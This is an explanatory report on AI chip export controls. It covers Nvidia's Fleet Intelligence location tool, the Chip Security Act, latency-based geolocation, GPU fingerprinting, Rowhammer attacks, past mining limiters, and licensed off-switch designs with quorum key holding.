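Publishing the agent's code makes the second and third rows easier to falsify, because an owner can start from a working program. This doesn't justify keeping the code secret, because a determined owner could still work out what a closed agent sends, and honest customers could no longer inspect it.

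The new requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence will let them verify the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, audits them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chips covered and no penalty for refusing. Nvidia also hasn't said how many of its chips are in use, so outsiders can't tell what share the 100,000 GPUs the tool covers represent. Nvidia's own cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands.

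A smuggler's shell company could avoid the requirement by not presenting itself as a neocloud, or it could present itself as one, run the agent during an audit, and remove the chips afterwards. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products have stayed where they are allowed to be, which suggests it doesn't consider the software sufficient.

Nvidia both sells the chips and judges the reports about them. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time and record the replies. Under this proposal, a single organisation would also be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Without such a record, even a perfect measurement of a chip's position would not show whether the chip had been smuggled.

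### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the original version. Before export, advanced AI chips would need "chip security mechanisms", which could include regular location checks through contact with a server. Exporters would have to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

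The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows more time and a wider choice of methods. A chip security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's premises also count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to track location: inspections, statements by companies, and signals the chip must answer. One method would be enough, according to Rehman, and the Commerce Department would choose it. The department would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement.

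A dishonest owner could defeat some of these options much more easily than others. A false company statement is very easy to make. Audits can find missing chips, but Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners might know when to expect them. The Malaysian smuggler who fooled inspectors would have passed an audit held on a day the smuggler had prepared for. A signal that the chip must answer can be repeated every hour, but the regulator has to trust the chip's reply.

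Exporters have a duty to report tampering, but they can report only what they observe. An owner who opened a chip to take its key would be unlikely to tell Nvidia, and if the theft succeeded, the monitoring reports would continue normally. If those reports stopped, regulators would have to decide how long a chip can go without reporting before that counts as credible evidence of tampering.

The March text also has a problem with new vulnerabilities. It requires reliable verification as far as practicable, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which protects companies from having to use technology that doesn't exist yet. But if researchers broke the chosen method two years later, the exporter could point out that it had been appropriate when the law was enacted. Supermicro needed three patches and a year to fix one signature check, so a rule on chip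 security should probably assume that methods will need replacing.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China, and was due before a House committee the next day, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. As of 9 December the Act was not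 yet law, and the negotiators may have changed the terms a House committee approved in March.

### Locating a chip by delay

A satellite navigation receiver works out its own position, so its owner can give it false signals or report a false result. Timing a reply avoids this problem. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that helped launch the idea, concludes that this method is less precise than GPS but much harder to deceive, and precise enough for export control.

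No signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after time *t*, the signal had time to travel to the chip and back, so the chip's distance *d* has a limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, about 300 kilometres per millisecond for light in empty space and about 200 in optical fibre.

Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Singapore but has moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a landmark server in Singapore must travel 5,200 km to reach the chips and return:

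5,200 km ÷ 300 km per millisecond ≈ 17 milliseconds at the speed of light

5,200 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 26 milliseconds in fibre

A chip really in Singapore could reply within a millisecond or two. The smuggler can't buy equipment that makes the Shenzhen chips reply that quickly, because the limit is physical. The table gives the greatest possible distance for each of several reply times.

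| Time until the reply arrives | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 45 km | 30 km |
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 17 ms | 2,550 km | 1,700 km |
| 26 ms | 3,900 km | 2,600 km |

A cautious regulator would use the speed-of-light column, since an owner might have a radio link faster than fibre.

An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near, provided that the chip itself replied. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a chip in Singapore might reply after 26 milliseconds if the network is busy, the route is indirect, or the owner has deliberately slowed the reply. The regulator could remove most of the accidental delays by repeating the test many times and using the fastest result. If every reply is still slow, the regulator has a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

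The landmark servers also have to be close to the declared sites. If a data centre is 1,300 km from the nearest landmark, its replies take at least 13 milliseconds through fibre, so the regulator has to accept replies that slow. But a signal travelling at the full speed of light could cover 1,950 km each way in that time, so the chips could be anywhere within that distance of the landmark. A landmark in the same city would reduce the uncertainty to tens of kilometres.

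The measured time includes the time the chip takes to receive the number, sign it and send it back. At the speed of light, every millisecond of uncertainty in this processing time adds 150 km of uncertainty about the chip's distance. According to Voltgrid News, CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the chip's processing time would have to be very predictable.

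Accuracy of 20 miles is more than enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, which are about 80 times that distance apart. But the check could not distinguish neighbouring data centres, or show that a chip in Singapore has not crossed the strait to Malaysia. It would therefore be most useful against long-distance smuggling, and much less useful against an owner who moves chips from a declared building to an undeclared one in the same city.

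CSET still considers timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible approach. It prefers them to video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for examination. It expects timed replies to become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, but also says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

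### Identifying the chip without a key

The timing test shows only the maximum distance to the device that sent the reply. To link the reply to a particular accelerator, the regulator relies on the attestation key, which must never leave the chip. A computer in Singapore with a stolen key would pass the test while the accelerator ran in Shenzhen.

TEE.fail showed that owners can cheaply extract such keys from server processors, but it did not extract one from an Nvidia accelerator. Tee and Happel mention that ion beams and laser microscopes might do so. These are laboratory instruments, so for now the danger comes mainly from states and rich smuggling networks.

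Tee and Happel's 2026 proposal replaces the key with a fingerprint, a measurement of small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. They obtain it with software alone, by making an accelerator's many processing units race repeatedly to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a unit reads depends on how many others reached the counter first, and the order varies from chip to chip.

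An owner could record a single fixed fingerprint and replay it forever, so the verifier sends the chip a random value, called a seed, that changes the delays and the choice of competitors in the race. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before a chip is sold, the maker runs the test with many seeds and stores the results. Later, the verifier sends the chip one of those seeds that it has never used before and compares the reply with the stored result.

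Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

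These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was easier than the real task in two ways. The software only had to pick the closest match from 24 known chips, whereas a regulator would have to distinguish among far more, some of which are likely to have similar fingerprints. A regulator would also need to recognise replies that don't come from a registered chip, such as those from a computer simulating one, and the experiment included no such replies.

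Speed is a more serious difficulty. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a round trip by fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen adds only 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of the total. An owner who ran the chip 1% faster could hide the entire distance. For 20-mile accuracy, the verifier would have to predict the running time to within about one part in 9,000. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might overclock the chip or optimise the test.

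A regulator could try to avoid this problem by measuring distance with a quick signed reply and checking identity with a slower fingerprint. But the two answers could come from different places. A computer in Singapore with the stolen key would answer the quick test itself and forward the slow one to the real chip in Shenzhen, much like the relay attacks on attested TLS. The fingerprint would show that the owner still had access to the chip, which is useful for finding chips that the owner has sold, but it would not show where the chip was.

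The maker would also need time to register each chip. Daily checks, each with a new seed, would use 1,825 seeds over five years. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registration would take almost 12 hours per chip. Weekly checks would reduce this to under two hours. For chips that owners already have, someone the regulator trusts would need to visit and run the registration, since an owner who ran it could supply false fingerprints from the start.

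The fingerprints must also stay stable for years, at different temperatures and after transport, which Tee and Happel have not yet tested. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting methods in reserve, so that an owner who defeated one could not be sure of passing the next check. This would help against an owner who has learned to simulate a chip, but probably less against an owner who has sped one up, because a faster chip might finish any of the tests early.

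### What an intruder could do with the agent

An outsider attacking Fleet Intelligence could target the agent on the customer's server, the records in Nvidia's cloud, or the process Nvidia uses to distribute new versions of the agent.

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects information without changing the server's settings. This limits the agent only when it works as intended. An intruder who exploited a flaw in it could use whatever rights the server gives it. Nvidia's introduction does not specify those rights, but monitoring software often has administrator rights because it reads low-level information about the machine.

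The agent has already had a security flaw. Its release notes for version 1.3.0, available on a third-party mirror of Nvidia's code repository, list a fix to prevent SQL injection. This is a very old type of mistake in which software inserts a user's text into a database command, so carefully chosen text can alter the command. The flaw was in a filter that selects which measurements to retrieve. The notes give no severity and no sign that anyone exploited it, and it is unclear whether an outsider could have reached the filter.

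This was probably a minor bug, and the public code may have helped someone notice it. Still, even a program that only reads data can have exploitable flaws. According to the same notes, Nvidia added checks on some of the values that the agent sends to the cloud service. These checks matter because a customer controls the agent and could use it to send malformed data. Nvidia can't use them to determine whether a plausible temperature or power reading is true.

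The records would also interest an intruder because they show how busy a company's chips are, as well as listing them. If 10,000 accelerators ran at full power for two months and then sat idle, a rival with the data could infer when the company started and finished training a large model. An investor could use the same figures to estimate a neocloud's sales before it published them. Version 1.3.0 turns off by default a component whose name suggests that it lists the programs running on each accelerator. If it does, reports from customers who keep the default no longer include some of the most sensitive information.

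Updates may be the most dangerous target. If intruders could insert malicious code into a new version, customers would install it themselves on thousands of servers. The flaw in AMI's firmware spread similarly, through the many brands that relied on one supplier. Nvidia's new requirement increases this risk because it makes more companies run the same software, including some that might have preferred to avoid it. Publishing the code helps customers detect a malicious change only if some of them read it and confirm that the finished program matches.

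### From the accelerator to the server

Neoclouds rent their chips to strangers, so an attack can also come from a customer. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack that starts as an ordinary program on an Nvidia graphics card. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that they gained "root" access, the highest level of control, on the server containing the card.

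The attack uses a weakness called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and accessing one row of cells very frequently can disturb the charge in the rows beside it enough to change some bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If a changed bit is in the tables that control which program may use which part of memory, the attacker's program can gain access to other programs' memory.

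Nvidia's recommended defence was error correction, in which the card stores extra bits so that it can repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. This was enough against earlier attacks, which changed between 16 and 758 bits per gigabyte on the RTX A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changed more than 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the same model with error correction turned off, a rate at which several errors sometimes fall in one block. With error correction turned on, an attacker could still take control, partly because the card continued to use damaged data for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error. An attacker could also crash the card about once an hour.

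Even before GPUThor, an attacker could take control of the server if error correction was off. *GPUBreach* (2026), published in May, described an attack that went from a user's program on the card to root access on the server, despite a hardware barrier meant to keep the card out of the server's memory. Nvidia had recommended error correction as the defence, and GPUThor removed it.

Lin and colleagues tested four Ampere workstation cards, three in the cloud. They tested no Hopper or Blackwell accelerators, and the ones used for the largest AI models have a different type of memory. GPUThor is therefore not evidence that anyone can take over a Blackwell server this way, but it does show that designers of a monitor should not assume that a program on the accelerator will stay confined to it.

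A tenant with root access to a server could read the agent's data, stop its reports or replace them with false ones. A company that had rented chips through an intermediary to avoid sanctions might want to hide how heavily it was using them, and the cloud company might not know that its reports were wrong. Attestation would limit the damage, because the tenant could not forge a Blackwell chip's signature without the key, but most of the telemetry is not protected in this way.

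The researchers told Nvidia about the attack on 29 April and agreed not to publish before 25 August, when Nvidia planned to issue a security notice. For almost four months, Nvidia knew that its recommended defence was inadequate, while its customers generally did not. Such a delay is normal and gives makers time to prepare, but a regulator relying on the same machines would want to be told early too.

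### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, Foster said that they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

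Foster supports the bill, and his is the only account of the conversations. But less than three weeks after his interview, Nvidia announced that it would require a tool for verifying location, which makes it difficult to argue that location verification is infeasible. A better objection is that it is untested. Nvidia's engineers may have meant only that they could make a chip answer a timed signal, which is much easier than making the answer reliable when the owner wants to deceive the server. The fingerprinting experiment used 24 chips and no attackers, and neither Nvidia's announcement nor its technical introduction mentions a test in which someone tried to defeat Fleet Intelligence.

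Other critics doubt that knowing a chip's location is useful. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In November 2026, the US government responded by issuing separate rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Enforcing limits on remote use will depend largely on cloud companies checking their customers' identities.

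This objection is right about what location checks can't do, but the checks would still give regulators some control if they pushed buyers from smuggling chips to renting them abroad. A renter depends on a cloud company that US officials can pressure, and can lose access when officials discover the arrangement, whereas someone who has smuggled chips into China keeps them.

The burden falls partly on honest companies. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for buyers who had already passed background checks, and worried about vilifying a whole region. But he was willing to promise that customers would use Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval. This suggests that many honest buyers would accept monitoring in exchange for easier access to chips, though they might not accept a monitor that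 could also switch the chips off. CSIS asks whether controls built into chips would damage foreign trust in American technology, an effect that is harder to measure than extra paperwork for resellers.

### Why supporters accept an imperfect check

Supporters argue that officials currently know little about where exported chips go. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a reported deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Even a check that only helped its few investigators decide where to look first would therefore be of some use.

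The check works better against large smugglers than small ones. Suppose that 1% of chips stop reporting in an ordinary month because of faults and network problems. If one server with eight chips stops reporting, the owner can plausibly say that it broke. If a company moves all of its 2,400 chips abroad, 2,400 stop reporting when the regulator would expect only 24. The owner could move them gradually, but would still have to explain why so many never resumed reporting. To keep the reports coming, the smuggler would have to extract thousands of keys or keep the genuine chips near the landmark servers, where they would be useless to a buyer who wanted them in China.

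This reasoning depends on the regulator knowing which chips should be reporting, and on each key belonging to one registered chip. It also assumes that owners face consequences when their chips stop reporting, because if the rule let them ignore failed checks, moving 2,400 chips would be as easy as moving eight.

The cost of the attack alone would deter smugglers less. The chips in the Russian case were worth about $37,500 each, so a smuggler with thousands of them could afford an expensive laboratory and still make a profit. But the laboratory would need time and specialists, and each additional person could inform the authorities. Some smugglers would presumably quit, while a network with government support would continue.

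In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that location checks were likely to be worth some sacrifices even if smugglers could get around them, because the chips are so valuable. A later report from CSET, where Lohn leads a team, concluded more cautiously that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. Lohn also recommended more funding for BIS, since someone has to visit the data centre when chips stop responding.

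## Performance limits and licensed off-switches

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Some proposals would make the chip stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission to run. Nobody has built such a chip for AI, but Nvidia has sold graphics cards that it deliberately slowed for one kind of work, and their owners had a financial reason to remove the limit.

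### The limit on mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people to run repetitive calculations on their computers. Nvidia announced that its new card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slow the card down. Nvidia offered miners a separate range of cards, called CMP, that could not produce graphics.

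TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit on crypto mining.

Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally removed much of the limit itself by releasing a test driver to developers without the complete code for slowing the card. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card's signature checks could not stop this driver, because it was Nvidia's own and had a valid signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but it had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it. Some protection remained, because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of its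 other checks for mining still worked.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. A revised version of the limit lasted longer than the first. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, restored 70% of full speed in August 2021 and full speed in May 2022, on every limited model except two. NiceHash was the first to unlock the cards fully, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate*.

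Miners had also found that they could use a card's full power by mining Ethereum and another currency at the same time. Ethereum had already stopped using mining when Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a currency very similar to Ethereum and found that the new driver raised the card's speed from 75 to 103 million calculations per second. The old driver had therefore slowed the card by only about 27%, perhaps because the mining software already worked around part of the limit.

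The limit probably made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners for a year, as intended. But it had to detect one kind of calculation without slowing others, so miners could defeat it by changing how they did the calculation. A chip designed to block unapproved AI training while allowing other work would have the same weakness, and a developer with a billion-dollar project could spend far more than miners on disguising its training.

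Some of Nvidia's CMP cards also had limits on general computing. Krohn (2026) reports in *FACEB13D exploit* that he and others removed these limits from a mining version of the A100, an AI accelerator.

### The theft from Nvidia

In February 2022, intruders broke into Nvidia's network. The company confirmed they had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had copied a terabyte of data, apparently including circuit diagrams and the source code for drivers and firmware.

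The group at first demanded an update from Nvidia rather than money. It told the company to "remove every lhr limitations" from its 30-series cards or see its hardware files published (Ducklin, 2022, *Ransomware with a difference*). In the same messages, the group claimed to be selling its own tool for removing the limit, although nobody would have needed the tool if Nvidia had complied. The tool's price was $1 million plus a share of the proceeds, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an official US investigation. It is unclear whether anyone paid.

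The group released about 150 gigabytes of data. The stolen material included two code-signing certificates, which are used to verify that software comes from its stated maker. Criminals later used them to sign malware.

Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, and the Cyber Safety Review Board received no evidence that any state was behind it. A London jury later found that Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old from Oxford, had carried out a series of hacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Teens Found Responsible For Lapsus$ Cyber-Attacks* lists Nvidia among his victims and explains that the jury could not find him guilty because psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial.

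A group this small could therefore steal signing credentials from a company that might one day hold the keys to an off-switch, so an off-switch has to withstand attacks on the people who run it as well as on the chip.

### What a licence contains

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed public design for an off-switch. It builds thousands of small checking circuits, called security blocks, into the chip. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version, using security hardware that chips already have, as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch. But a skilled attacker might defeat that version by attacking a single point in the chip.

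A chip with a licensed off-switch stops by default and needs regular permission to keep running. The design doesn't rely on an "off" command because a smuggler could block one by keeping the chip offline in a shielded room.

To get permission, a block generates a random number *n*. The chip's owner passes the number to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of states. If the authoriser agrees, it signs the number with its private licensing key, LK, and returns the result:

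*licence* = Sign<sub>LK</sub>(*n*)

The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, then adds a set amount to a counter called the usage allowance. Each operation the block permits lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a licensed chip needs a new licence to use it.

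A licence is little more than a signature on a random number. It does not restrict what the owner computes, so the chip does not have to detect AI training the way Nvidia's limit had to detect mining. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only approved workloads or particular models.

Attestation relies on a secret key stored in the chip, but a licensed off-switch needs only a public key there, because the authoriser keeps the secret key. An owner who opened the chip or used an attack like TEE.fail therefore could not steal the secret key from it.

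A chip without a secret, however, cannot prove which chip it is. A company with 500 declared accelerators in Singapore could leave them idle and submit random numbers from 500 others in Shenzhen, and the authoriser could not tell. One of Petrie's alternatives would help by having the block send its permanent identity and a count of the licences it has used, instead of a random number. The resulting licence would work only in that block, so the authoriser could refuse to license any chip listed as stolen. The authoriser would still need a location check or an inspection to find out that a chip had moved.

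### Why the design needs thousands of checks

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block controls a simple function that the chip needs to work, such as whether a piece of data goes left or right, so an attacker who merely destroyed the blocks would break the chip.

Suppose an attacker can disturb the chip's voltage in a way that gets past any one block 99% of the time. If the blocks fail independently, the chance of getting past 1,000 of them at once is

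0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

An attacker who alters the circuits permanently can disable the blocks one at a time. If an ion beam could disable a block every ten minutes, 10,000 blocks on one chip would take 69 days of continuous work. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and unlocking that many at this rate would take a single machine about 1,900 years. His main opponent is a secret project with a billion dollars, which could buy many machines but probably not enough. Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale is much stronger here than it was for TEE.fail, where one key took minutes to extract.

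Both calculations assume that the blocks share no weakness. Supermicro's signature check failed because of a mistake in its logic, and 10,000 copies of a flawed check would all fail in the same way. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip. The table lists his answers to the main attacks on the chip.

| Attack | Petrie's answer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
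| Using an old licence again | The block never accepts the same number twice | A sound random number generator, or a reliable counter |
| Running work on circuits that no block controls | Several blocks control every path through the chip | An audit of the maker's full layout |
| Disturbing a check with voltage or a laser | Thousands of checks at random times, and detectors that cancel the allowance | Blocks that do not all fail together |
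| Editing the circuits | Security transistors sit beside ones the chip needs, so a slip ruins the chip | Features too small for common tools |
| Extracting secret keys | The main design has none; others use a different secret in each block | Keeping any stored secrets from leaking through power use |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Auditors check the design and take apart a sample of chips | Recognising a small change among billions of transistors |
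| Breaking the cryptography | Blocks use different algorithms, and some use none | Room for several designs on one chip |

The defence against old licences is very strong. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received new licences twice a day for five years. The authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. Because the random numbers are 128 bits long, the chance that a new random number would match any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

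The blocks without cryptography are less secure, but they would still protect the chip if a mathematical breakthrough or a quantum computer let attackers forge signatures. The authoriser and the block would share a list of 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to supply 50 that the block chose at random. After five years, an attacker who had recorded every licence might know half the list and would have to guess about 25 bits. This would take up to 34 million guesses, or roughly a year at one per second.

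The backdoor is harder to rule out. A change to the design would appear in every chip, so even a small sample would include it, but inspectors would need a trustworthy design to compare the chips with. Petrie ranks a state that takes part in making the chips as the most ambitious threat, above the billion-dollar project.

Ansari lists the design among mechanisms with no working prototype. He praises its redundancy but objects that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single barrier around them. A single guard processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect, but it would bring back the single point of failure that Petrie wants to avoid.

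### A games console that resisted its owners

Games consoles offer some evidence of how long a device can resist hacking by its owner. Microsoft built the Xbox One, released in 2013, to run only approved software, and owners could open it at home and spend as long as they liked trying to hack it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* credits the console's layered defences and hardened start-up process for keeping it largely unhacked for more than a decade, while hackers broke into other consoles of the period.

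In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, a successful attack on the Xbox One. TechSpot describes it as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. According to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026), Bliss disturbs the supply voltage to attack the console's root of trust, which Microsoft cannot rewrite in consoles it has already sold.

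TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model, not the later One S and One X, and requires complicated changes to the hardware.

The Xbox One's defences lasted twelve years, much longer than the five that Petrie uses in his calculations for an AI chip. An off-switch that lasted half as long would still work until the chip had lost much of its value. The console also had an easier task than Nvidia's mining limit, since it only had to check whether software was approved, not work out what the software was doing. A licensed chip would share this advantage.

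But the Xbox One is famous because it was an exception. Its predecessor, the Xbox 360, was hacked years earlier with a similar kind of attack. A console is worth a few hundred dollars, while a stolen AI server is worth hundreds of thousands. And a government that had broken into the Xbox One in 2016 would have had no reason to announce it. Petrie's design directly addresses Bliss, because an attacker would have to repeat such a disturbance across thousands of separate circuits. No one will know whether it can withstand attacks in practice until someone builds the chip and lets people like Gaasedelen try to break it.

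### What someone could do with the licensing key

Removing the secret from the chip makes the authoriser's key far more valuable. A thief who copied that key could issue unlimited licences without honest owners noticing, and every smuggled chip that accepted the key would run as if it had no off-switch.

Turning chips off requires stopping their supply of signed licences, which a thief cannot do with a copied key alone. The authoriser could do it, as could a government that gives it orders, or an intruder who destroys every copy of the key or cuts the connection to the chips. A group like Lapsus$ could steal the key, destroy the other copies and sell licences to the chips' owners.

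Suppose one key licenses a million chips, and each licence lasts three days. If signing stops on Monday, all the chips will have stopped by Thursday. Any that lose power in the meantime will stop at once, because their allowances return to zero. Restarting chips would also be a large task, because a data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks in each would need a billion licences after a power cut.

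Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several countries or regions so that no single fire or attack could destroy it, though each backup also gives thieves another target. He also proposes making licences last for days, to leave time for repairs, and planning emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Longer licences would protect owners better but would also let a stolen chip run for longer if the thief kept it powered.

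He would store the key in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign messages without releasing the key. These make the key hard to copy, but an intruder who controlled the computer that sends requests to the module could still request signatures, and so could a careless employee. Nvidia's test driver had a valid signature, and the mistake was in what the company had signed. A licence issued by mistake would at least expire, whereas that driver never did.

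Recovering from the theft of a key would be difficult because the public key is part of the circuitry. Petrie put it there so that nobody could replace it with a false one, but this also prevents the authoriser from replacing a stolen key in chips it has already licensed. He therefore suggests using a different key for each batch. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. The authoriser would have to store the keys separately so that intruders could not steal all 100 at once.

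### Dividing the key among several parties

Petrie's main protection against theft is a quorum, in which several independent parties have to cooperate before anyone can issue a licence. Each party could hold its own key, for example, and the block would accept a licence only if enough parties had signed it. Clipper divided each chip's key between two agencies for the same reason.

If a licence needs signatures from *s* of *h* key holders, a thief has to compromise *s* holders to forge it. No licences can be issued if *h* − *s* + 1 holders refuse to sign or lose their keys.

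| Holders | Signatures needed | Holders a thief must compromise | Holders who can stop all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the number of holders, so with five holders, any rule that makes forgery harder also makes a shutdown easier. Requiring all five signatures would give the best protection against theft, but it would let any one government stop every chip. Requiring three out of five is a reasonable compromise. Adding holders would improve both figures, but each licence would take more work.

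These numbers offer little protection if the key holders are not independent. Five regulators that bought the same model of security module could all lose their keys to one flaw. If three of the five were close allies, they could agree to switch off the other two countries' chips. Petrie leaves open who should hold the keys and how the holders should decide. Rivals negotiating a treaty would probably find this harder to settle than the circuit design, because each side would want enough votes to block a shutdown of its own chips and to force one on the other's.

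A quorum also cannot reassure a buyer who suspects that the chip accepts some other key. Petrie acknowledges that outsiders could trust the system only after a detailed investigation of the design, the factory and how the keys were installed. Without that investigation, a government may suspect a hidden switch even if the chip's maker denies it, as China did with Nvidia's H20.

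## The accusation of a backdoor in Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chip and switch it off remotely. Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contains either function or shown that it lacks them, and a buyer would find their absence very hard to confirm.

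### What China alleged

The US government had blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the CAC cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and disabling chips was mature. The CAC also mentioned calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. It did not identify a suspicious circuit or piece of firmware, or describe any test of an H20.

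The two alleged functions closely match an American proposal. Before he helped introduce the Chip Security Act, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill was milder. According to CSIS, the draft avoided suggesting a mandatory kill switch and put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. CGTN, China's state broadcaster, wrongly reported in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* that the bill provided for a remote kill switch. Still, a plan to study ways of slowing chips would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer.

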